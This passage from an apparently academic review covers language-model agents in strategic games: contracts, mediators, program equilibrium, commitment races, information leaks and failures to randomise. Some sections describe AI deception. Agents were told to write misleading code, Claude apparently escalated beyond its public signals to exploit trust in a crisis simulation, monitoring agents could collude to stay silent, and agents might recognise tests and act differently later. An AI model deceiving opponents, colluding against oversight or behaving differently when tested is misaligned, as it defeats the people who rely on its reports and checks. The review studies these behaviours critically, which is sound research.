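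Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The gain rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% with no mechanism. These figures describe the population after the models that handled a mechanism badly had largely disappeared.

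A contract can also divide the gains from cooperation so unevenly that a player ends up worse off than if everyone had defected. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned that way. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude had probably agreed to give up more points than it received, though its average varied so much between runs that a few bad contracts could explain the low score.

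### Contracts that exist only in the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that were described in the prompt but not enforced, using 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI. Each scenario has the structure of a small game such as the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. In one scenario, two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model chose for both sides in separate calls.

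To add a contract, the researchers appended a few sentences telling the model that the other party had signed a binding agreement to take a particular action, usually the cooperative one. In fact, the other party was the same model, free to choose either action, and it had read the same claim about its counterpart. In the version with messages, the researchers told the model only that the other party intended to take the action.

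Across six models, the described contracts raised the share of outcomes with the highest total welfare by 3 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. There is no theoretical reason to expect a much larger increase, since in the prisoner's dilemma defecting remains the best response even when a contract guarantees that the other player will cooperate.

In Chicken, the contracts made outcomes worse. Both sides took the aggressive action in 6% of cases at baseline, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Aggression is the best response to an opponent that is bound to back down, so each side responded sensibly to a false statement. The higher figure for contracts suggests that models gave a described contract more weight than a described intention, as they should if the description is true. An opponent could exploit this by inventing a contract, unless the agent can check whether the contract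 exists.

Adding a mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, the largest gain of any mechanism. But this mediator only recommended an action, usually the cooperative one, which the model could ignore. The gain therefore measures how readily these models follow a trusted adviser. A model that follows the advice can still lose if its opponent ignores it, whereas the mediators in CoopEval could protect a player even if it was the only one to delegate.

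### Programs that read each other

In a program game, a set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own program. Two copies of CliqueBot are in program equilibrium, but if one player adds even a blank line to its code, the programs are no longer identical and both defect.

A program can instead look for a proof of how its opponent will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

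Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if their search allows long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that "a proof of *P* would make *P* true", then it can prove *P*. Here *P* is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. DupocBot's code guarantees that a short enough proof of *P* would make *P* true, so the system can prove *P*, and both copies find a proof.

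The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two programs play each other, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever length of proof they allow.

### Programs written by language models

A model has to understand an opponent's code to use it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models have since overtaken all 12.

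The researchers then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each player wrote a program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. While playing, a program could also read its opponent's current code. The researchers gave the players one of three aims: to maximize their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped.

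The programs broadly matched these instructions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, the players told to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Those told to deceive tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead a reader. Players with no instruction about deception mixed defence with exploitation.

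The deceptive players did not earn much more than their opponents, and the cooperative players lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Because the researchers asked for deception, this experiment can't show how often models would deceive through code on their own.

It also provides only limited evidence about program equilibrium. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Most of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. Running the same matches with the code hidden from opponents would show how much reading it contributed.

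In a simulation where successful types of player spread, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, payoff-maximizing players displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive players. Players instructed to cooperate can therefore persist in one game and die out in another, even when every program is readable.

### When transparency helps players collude

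Duclaux and colleagues studied how the amount of information changes the outcome, using eight fixed programs rather than language models. Pairs of programs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. When programs could read each other fully, there were fully cooperative equilibria, and each gave DupocBot a probability of at least 1/9. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, every random starting mix ended in full cooperation.

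Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. In the partial-information version, each program received only probabilities for which program it was facing, and it cooperated if the opponent was likely enough to be one it would normally cooperate with. More information generally led to more cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the simulated populations. The exceptions were narrow ranges where programs had little information about each other.

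Information about an opponent's program makes a difference only if it reveals a change in behaviour. Suppose each player could always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes are then just those of the original game, leaving aside randomised choices of program. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent beforehand has the same weakness if the agent can recognise the tests and behave differently afterwards. An agent's prompt gives an opponent weaker evidence than a program does, because the same prompt can produce different moves.

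Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. If both would be better off staying silent but each is tempted to report, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Letting the agents read each other's code could then help them stay silent. A designer should therefore limit what agents can learn about each other when they are meant to report faults, and let them learn more when they are trading partners meant to honour a deal.

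### Simulating an AI player before meeting it

A person usually can't run a copy of an opponent to see what it will do, but may be able to do this with an AI agent. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, examine when this helps, using a game in which Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

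| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does best with a robot that takes the money, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send an honest robot, and she would save money by not checking. Instead, both players randomize. With these payoffs, Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without checking, while Bob sends an honest robot 98% of the time. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000, so both gain a great deal.

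This no longer works if the robot chooses at random and Alice can learn only the probabilities. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time, since she expects to at least break even on the loan. Bob therefore has a reason to lower the robot's cooperation rate to about 5/6. Alice then gains almost nothing by trusting it and can't recover the cost of the simulation, so the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

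Alice can solve this problem if she has a safer way to invest, such as trusting the robot partially without the robot knowing. Partial trust pays each player $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. Alice now switches from full to partial trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, which Bob doesn't want. At 88%, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, so if simulation is cheap enough, she can pay for it and both players profit in the resulting equilibrium.

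Being open to simulation can also hurt an agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can safely reveal that it chooses each move with equal probability, but not which move it will play, so it should use randomness that its opponent can't reproduce.

Simulation can also make new threats possible. A threat works only if its target knows about it, and a player that simulates its opponent will discover any threat in the opponent's program. If the player would then give in, the opponent has a reason to include one. A player known never to simulate its opponent would be harder to threaten, for the same reason that Schelling's unreachable bargainer has an advantage.

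### Extortion and the order of commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the danger of such commitments with a simple game. One player has a coin and can give it to a second player, who can then trigger a nuclear disaster that destroys both. Without commitment, the owner keeps the coin, because the second player would never carry out the threat. If the second player can first deploy an irrevocable program that triggers the disaster unless the owner hands over the coin, the owner's best response is to do so.

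Who commits first can decide the outcome even if the order of moves in the game stays the same. If the owner first commits to keeping the coin whatever happens, the other player gains nothing by adding a program that would destroy them both.

Landis and Schwartzbach studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that their creators can no longer control. They call a game resilient if letting players commit to such contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They examined two escrow systems that hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. One was resilient, but in the other a seller could commit to a program that forced the buyer to dispute an item the buyer had received, and so lose a deposit. Systems that do the same job for honest users can therefore differ greatly in how open they are to extortion.

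Players in CoopEval can reject contracts, which avoids the simplest form of this problem. But the right to refuse protects a player only if nobody can commit earlier. If one agent could first bind itself to reject every contract except its own, the others would have to choose between its terms and mutual defection.

### Commitment races and possible ways out

If the first player to commit has an advantage, every player has a reason to hurry. In a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could lead AI systems to commit too soon, before they understand the situation or one another. They might avoid learning about an opponent, since discovering that it had already committed would give them a reason to yield. Hasty commitments may also conflict, so that both sides carry out threats neither wanted to.

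In the territorial dispute from the start of the report, each country gets 2 if neither mobilises and 0 if both do. If only one mobilises, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. A country that visibly commits to mobilising before its rival can respond gets 3. If each must decide whether to commit before seeing the other's decision, they are playing the simultaneous game again, only earlier and with less information. In its mixed equilibrium, each country commits half the time. Both therefore mobilise a quarter of the time, and each averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get if neither mobilised.

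It is unclear how language models would behave in such a race. CoopEval required consent, and the players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment submitted their programs at the same time, so neither study let one model bind itself to a threat before the other could act.

One reply is that committing first helps only if the opponent will yield. If others know that an agent ignores threats meant to exploit it, they have no reason to make such threats. But refusing to yield is also a commitment, and it works only if others learn of it before they commit themselves. If the rival has already bound itself to mobilise, a country that refuses to yield gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding.

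Conditional commitments can reduce the pressure to be first. Each country could submit a program that stays at peace if the other's program will do the same, and mobilises otherwise. Neither country then gains by switching to a program that always mobilises, because it would get 0 instead of 2. The programs can respond to each other regardless of which was written first. They can still clash if the players disagree about acceptable terms, as when each partner in Battle of the Sexes insists on their own favourite event. A player can also use a conditional program to extort the other.

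Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the instructions people give their agents that leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. The people don't have to agree on who should win or predict what their agents will do.

Suppose the two countries agree that an arbitrator will settle the dispute if both their agents choose to mobilise, which gives each country 0.5 instead of 0. If the agents choose as they did before, neither country can lose. If they clash a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.625.

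The agents must keep choosing as though a clash would still give them 0. If they respond to the softer outcome, each mobilises two thirds of the time in the mixed equilibrium. They then clash in 4/9 of cases, and the average payoff falls to 1.33, lower than without the arbitrator. Each country therefore needs evidence that the other's agent will bargain as before, which requires some of the transparency that the other commitments need.

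## How intended moves and private limits leak

A player that wants to prove it will keep a deal can gain by letting others read its plans, but in matching pennies or a price negotiation, a player usually does better if its opponent learns nothing in advance. A language model agent can leak its intended move or private limits in four ways. The interface may show its move before the opponent chooses, or the software around it may forward its private notes. The agent may also reveal the information in its own messages, or play so regularly that an opponent can predict its moves without seeing any message.

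### What a leak costs

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies correctly predicts the agent's choice with probability *q*. The opponent wins 1 when it is right and loses 1 otherwise, so it earns 2*q* − 1 a round on average. That is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.5 at 75%.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that always plays paper wins a point when the agent plays rock and loses a point when the agent plays scissors. If the agent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points a round without having to predict any particular move.

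A leaked limit can cost a bargainer part of the gains from trade. In Schelling's example, the buyer values a house at $20,000 and hopes to pay $16,000. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay up to $20,000 can hold out for nearly that much, so the leak could cost the buyer almost $4,000. But if the seller had assumed that the buyer would pay $25,000, learning the truth would lower the price. A limit is worth hiding only if it is better for the opponent than what the opponent already assumes.

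### Moving first in a chat

In an ordinary chat, the user reads the model's message before replying. If the user asks the model to start a game of rock-paper-scissors, the user sees the model's move before choosing and can win every round.

*The Rock Paper Scissors eval*, a 2025 blog post, illustrates this with models from Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The blogger sent each model much the same messages, asking it to go first and then playing the winning reply. Almost every model opened with rock and followed it with scissors. When the blogger asked why such a clever program couldn't win, Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed its losses to chance. GPT-4o and o1-preview recognised the problem only after the blogger told them they could never win, and DeepSeek-R1 had to be told three times. The test was informal and used about one conversation with each model, and the models are now old,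 so it can't show how common the mistake is.

Two of the models offered to play simultaneously instead, and o1-preview proposed counting to three. A chat alone can't make moves simultaneous, because one message always arrives before the other. The model could claim to have chosen silently, but unless the interface stores hidden text between turns, that choice isn't saved anywhere. The model would pick its move after reading the user's, so the user's move would leak instead of the model's.

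Randomising doesn't help here either, because the user sees each move before replying. A referee that withheld the model's move until the user had chosen would prevent the leak.

### Private notes sent by mistake

In 2024 Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a negotiation benchmark in which each model writes its private notes and its public message in a single reply, and a program separates them. Six agents bargain for 24 rounds over five issues in a construction project, such as where to build and how much compensation to pay. Each agent has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A final deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five agents, including the two that hold a veto.

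The prompt tells each agent to put its reasoning between scratchpad tags, its public message between answer tags, and its notes for the next turn between plan tags. The program forwards the text inside the answer tags. If a model omits those tags, the program forwards the whole reply, including the scratchpad. One small model, for example, wrote "answer" between asterisks instead of using the tag.

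Two teams at the University of Amsterdam reran the benchmark and found this fault. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) counted replies with formatting errors of this kind. The rate was zero for GPT-4o mini and for three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, and 0.4% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. It ranged from 38.8% to 66.5% for four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The count includes replies whose only error was missing tags around a proposed deal, so it may overstate how much private text leaked.

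The original study measured leaks differently, using a language model to judge whether an agent had revealed private information. The two measures often give different results. For Qwen 2.5 7B, García and colleagues found formatting leaks in 45.8% of replies, but the judge flagged only 7.3% because it counted an exposed plan as a leak only if the plan revealed scores. The judge also flagged 5.4% of Phi-4's replies, nearly all of which were correctly formatted, so an agent can reveal private information in its public message even when the filter works.

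Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, traced most of the leaks in their own runs to the missing tags. They repaired the code so that it accepts public messages with small formatting errors and ends the negotiation when it finds no public message. They then compared six models that were prone to leaking, with 20 games each. The table leaves out the games that the repaired code ended early, and its deal counts are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

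| Model | Leak rate before | Leak rate after | Successful deals before | Successful deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.42% | 0% | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.62% | 0% | 13 of 20 | 8 of 18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.77% | 0.38% | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.81% | 0% | 6 of 20 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.23% | 0.32% | 6 of 20 | 1 of 12 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.12% | 0% | 5 of 20 | 4 of 18 |

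The repair nearly eliminated the leaks. The new count is based on forbidden words such as "scratchpad" in the public message, so it could miss an agent that revealed its scores in ordinary prose, although the researchers also checked outcomes by hand. An opponent may need to see only one scratchpad to gain an advantage, and a negotiation has so many messages that, before the repair, even Ministral-8B's low leak rate produced at least one leak in each of its 20 games.

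Carrasco Pollo and colleagues write that agreement rates fell because agents could no longer see private information that had helped them make deals. Their results give this claim little support. The rate of successful deals fell for four models but rose for the other two, including Llama-3-8B, which had leaked the most. Across all six models, the rate was 31% before the repair and 30% after it. With so few games, none of the changes for individual models is statistically significant.

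Private information may also matter little in this benchmark. García and colleagues had the lead negotiator propose a deal without hearing from anyone else. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 80% to 90% of these runs, compared with 80% when all six agents talked. The shared description of the game names parties such as the Environmental League and explains what is at stake in each issue, so the lead negotiator can guess most of the other agents' preferences from their roles before they write anything.

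These formatting leaks mostly affect small models, but they matter for interpreting experiments. If a program forwards a small model's scratchpad to its opponents, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model is unusually open or that its opponents are skilled at reading others.

### Saying too much

An agent can also leak information in a message that the software handles correctly. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, on subjects such as funding and admissions. Each agent had some information it could share and some that would hurt it if it came out. The private information affected which deals were possible, so an agent couldn't ignore it.

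In one condition, the researchers told each agent which items were private and what it would lose by disclosing them. In the other, the agent had to work out what was sensitive. The researchers then used GPT-5 to judge from the whole conversation whether each private item had leaked, in full or in part.

| Model | Items leaked without instructions | Items leaked with instructions | Difference (points) |
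|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 4.1 |

Telling the agents what to keep private lowered leakage by only about five points for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions, but its detailed results show that this is the rate without them.)

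Most of these leaks were partial, and the method may exaggerate them. For each item, the evaluator answered a question that named the secret, such as whether one could infer that a chairman had a personal financial interest in a project. Knowing what to look for makes a hint much easier to spot, and an opponent in a real negotiation would not have that help. Full disclosures are a safer guide, and with instructions they ranged from 5.0% of private items for GPT-5 to 10.5% for Llama 4 Maverick.

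Some disclosure may also be sensible, since agents can't find a deal that suits everyone if nobody reveals a constraint. Juneja and colleagues report that task completion tended to rise with leakage, and they describe a trade-off between the task and privacy. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest completion scores, so a model can do better on both. Agreement was also rare despite the disclosures. GPT-4 agents, which leaked the most, all accepted the same proposal in only 13.5% of negotiations without instructions and 9.2% with them, and Claude and Llama agents never did.

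The party game The Chameleon gives a cleaner measure of the harm from leaks, because it has a winner. All the players see the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player in turn says one word as a hint, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the players catch the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret and wins if the guess is right. The others therefore need hints clear enough for them to recognise one another but too vague to give the secret away.

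In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025), language models played in groups of four with 16 possible words. GPT-5 players caught a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but never won, so the chameleon must have guessed the secret word every time they caught it.

The GPT-5 players would have won more often by giving meaningless hints. If players do this and always vote for whoever spoke first, they catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. A chameleon with no information guesses wrong 15 times in 16, so the group wins 23% of its games. Given how often the GPT-5 players actually voted out the chameleon, they would have matched this rate if it had guessed wrong just 37% of the time.

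The same model gave the hints and guessed the secret, which is a reason to discount the result slightly. A chameleon built on another model might associate words differently and guess less well. However, the other models tested also revealed too much, and instructions to conceal more made little difference. Directly altering the internal activity of models with public weights worked better, so the models don't seem completely unable to be vague.

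A leak can cost a shopping agent money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget "unless necessary".

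When buyers had a budget 20% above the retail price, some paid more than retail. In a sample of these negotiations, the researchers commonly found that the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered, the seller set its price close to that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. A buyer that discloses a $1,200 budget for an item that retails for $1,000 can overpay by up to $200.

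Zhu and colleagues do not report how often buyers disclosed their budgets, so this is evidence that the leak happens, but not of how often. The problem was also avoidable at the time, since GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never paid above retail, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models sometimes did.

A large budget also made buyers bargain less. They tended to accept the first price within their budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Disclosure may therefore not explain all the money that buyers with large budgets lost. An experimenter could separate the two effects by using a scripted seller and varying whether it is told the budget.

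### Predictable play

An agent that reveals nothing can still lose if its moves follow a pattern. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked a small model, Mistral v0.3, for the equilibrium of matching pennies, and it correctly answered that each player should show heads half the time. But when asked to play 1,000 times, it chose heads 77.9% of the time. An opponent that knew of this bias could earn 0.56 a round. When the prompt told the model to play the equilibrium, the share of heads rose to 81.6% and the opponent's potential gain to 0.63.

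An opponent would notice the bias quickly. If a player chooses heads 77.9% of the time, heads will be the majority in about 92% of five-play runs.

In rock-paper-scissors, the same model played rock 51.6% of the time, scissors 48.4% and never paper. The best reply was rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors, so it wins about 48% of rounds and never loses. Paper beats the model's most common move but loses to scissors almost as often.

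Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, found the same gap between knowledge and play across 20 models. The models correctly said that each move in rock-paper-scissors should have a probability of one third, but their choices systematically departed from it. Habits from training text, such as favouring the word "rock", could not fully explain this, because the models still favoured certain positions in the list when the researchers replaced the moves with meaningless labels. OpenAI's o1 favoured the first option, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last.

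### Do code and newer models fix it?

A model that can't produce random choices can often write a program that does. Silva's model wrote correct code for ordinary matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. It failed when Silva changed the payoffs so that the other player gained 7 instead of 1 when both showed heads. The model should then have shown heads only a fifth of the time, but its code still tossed a fair coin. An opponent could exploit this by always showing heads, which would raise its average payoff from 0.6 to 3. (The model's own average would stay at 0, because in this game one player's gain is not always the other's loss.)

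An agent using a source of randomness therefore needs two further abilities: recognising that it should randomise and finding the right probabilities. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, isolated the first with a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one unused horse in each round, and the faster horse wins a point. If one player sends out its horses in random order, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of them, so all of the opponent's plans earn the same number of points on average. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use a random order.

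Before each move, the program privately offered the model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored it, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it much more often when the prompt said this and they were playing one another. Against the weaker models, they stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' habits, which is the better choice against a predictable player. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

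Some later evidence looks more encouraging. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), models played 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a record of earlier moves. When models played copies of themselves, most used the three moves about equally often. They also roughly broke even against a program that countered their most frequent move.

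Playing each move equally often is safe only when the equilibrium calls for it. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper, which makes the equilibrium three fifths scissors and one fifth each rock and paper. Many models still played each move about a third of the time, and an opponent could earn an average of 0.67 a round against that by always playing paper. Equal shares can also hide a pattern, since a player that cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each a third of the time, but an opponent that spots the cycle wins every round.

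Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though none of the strongest now available. They played one-shot versions of matching pennies in which one prize varied. With a base prize of $100 and the largest bonus, the payoffs were:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
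| **Row plays Bottom** | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

The row player should still play Top only half the time, because any other mix gives the column player a move that it prefers. The column player should play Left an eighth of the time. All six models went for the large prize when they reasoned before answering, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as the row player. If a model plays Top 97% of the time, an opponent that always plays Right earns $197 on average instead of its equilibrium $150, and the model earns $103 instead of $187.50.

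Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single move instead of randomizing. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

When the bonus was small enough to make the two moves equally attractive, the models nearly always picked whichever move the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Foster had listed each move first in half of the prompts, so the models appeared to mix evenly.

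Foster also removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability. If the two probabilities differed, the models almost always chose the likelier letter, even when told to pick it 75% of the time. Showing the models their earlier choices changed the pattern but did not make the choices random. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, when about 12 would do so by chance. If a model played repeated matching pennies like this, an opponent that bet on a switch every time would earn between 0.6 and 0.98 a round, even though the model showed each face half the time.

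A tool that returned random numbers almost completely solved the stated-probability task. All six models used it nearly every time, and their remaining errors were about as large as chance would produce. In the game, where the models had to choose the probabilities themselves, the results varied:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool in nearly every decision and GPT-6 Luna in 85% of those with a bonus above the smallest. Foster found no significant gain for an opponent against either.
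- Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of those decisions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 38% of the decisions with the largest bonus.
- Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used it in 94% of the decisions with a bonus above the smallest, but its choices as the column player were still far from equilibrium.

An opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemma, Gemini, Nemotron and Qwen3.8. Newer models and random numbers therefore fix the problem for only some agents, and a model that can follow given probabilities won't necessarily choose good ones itself.

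Foster points out that an opponent could learn these habits from one copy of a model and use them against another. But the opponent would need to know roughly what the agent's prompt looks like, because the habits can depend on details such as the order of the options. When told to choose between two letters with equal probability, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the letter named in the instruction in 35% of cases when that letter was listed first and 67% when it was listed second, so an opponent that guessed the order wrong would bet on the wrong letter.

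## Simulated crises and markets

The games in the earlier sections are small enough to solve, so we can compare a model's move with the best one available. Simulated crises and markets are much larger. Agents choose from long lists of options over many turns, write to one another freely, and build up records that others can read. Researchers can therefore study how an agent uses a reputation or handles several offers at once, which they can't do with a two-by-two game. But nobody has worked out the equilibria of these simulations, so it is often unclear whether a surprising move is a mistake. Move order is also harder to control, since it can depend on details of the software or on how fast an agent replies.

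### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

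In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly announced an action, called its signal, and privately chose the action it would actually take. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

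Both sides moved simultaneously, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. One passage of the paper describes signals as a channel within the turn, but the detailed procedure rules this out. A signal could therefore affect only later turns, mainly by letting the opponent check whether the player had done what it declared. The announcements in Shi and colleagues' games, by contrast, could influence the opponent's current move.

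| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The paper's text gives an average match rate of about 70%, but these three rates average 65.7%.

Claude usually did what it signaled when it chose a mild action, but usually went further than its signal when it chose a more extreme one. Actions scored below 200 matched the signal 84% of the time. Actions between 200 and 500 went further than the signal 70% of the time, and those above 500 did so 60% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

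The way Payne measured matches could produce part of this pattern. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so signaling a formal protest (3) and then sending troops across the border (50) counts as a match. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also sorted the turns by action, and a player's most extreme actions would tend to go beyond its signals even if the two differed at random. Claude did go beyond its signals more often than it fell short of them, unlike the other two models, but this is weaker evidence of a deliberate plan than the breakdown by action suggests.

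Accidents also complicate the count. In 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions, the simulation substituted a more extreme action and told only the player whose action it had replaced. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000. The paper lists GPT-5.2 as signalling 725 and acting at 1,000, and presents this as the moment it exploited its reputation for restraint.

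Opponents rated GPT-5.2's signals highly credible in 52% of assessments, Claude's in 51% and Gemini's in 21%. These ratings follow the match rates, but the models needed little insight to produce them, because the prompt showed the opponent's last five turns and labelled the matches.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline to the other models, despite its credibility. Its opponents learned that it would hold back, so they could safely escalate. Being predictable helps a player only if the opponent's best response is one the player wants.

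Threats had no clear effect. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Nothing bound the players to carry out their threats, so there is little theoretical reason to expect a higher rate. But Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so we can't tell whether threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or neither.

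The paper also reports a modest first-mover advantage, because the side labelled the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. But the aggressor didn't move first, and if both sides were equally likely to win each game, it would still win 10 or more about 41% of the time.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no announced deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the one holding more territory won. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

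| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

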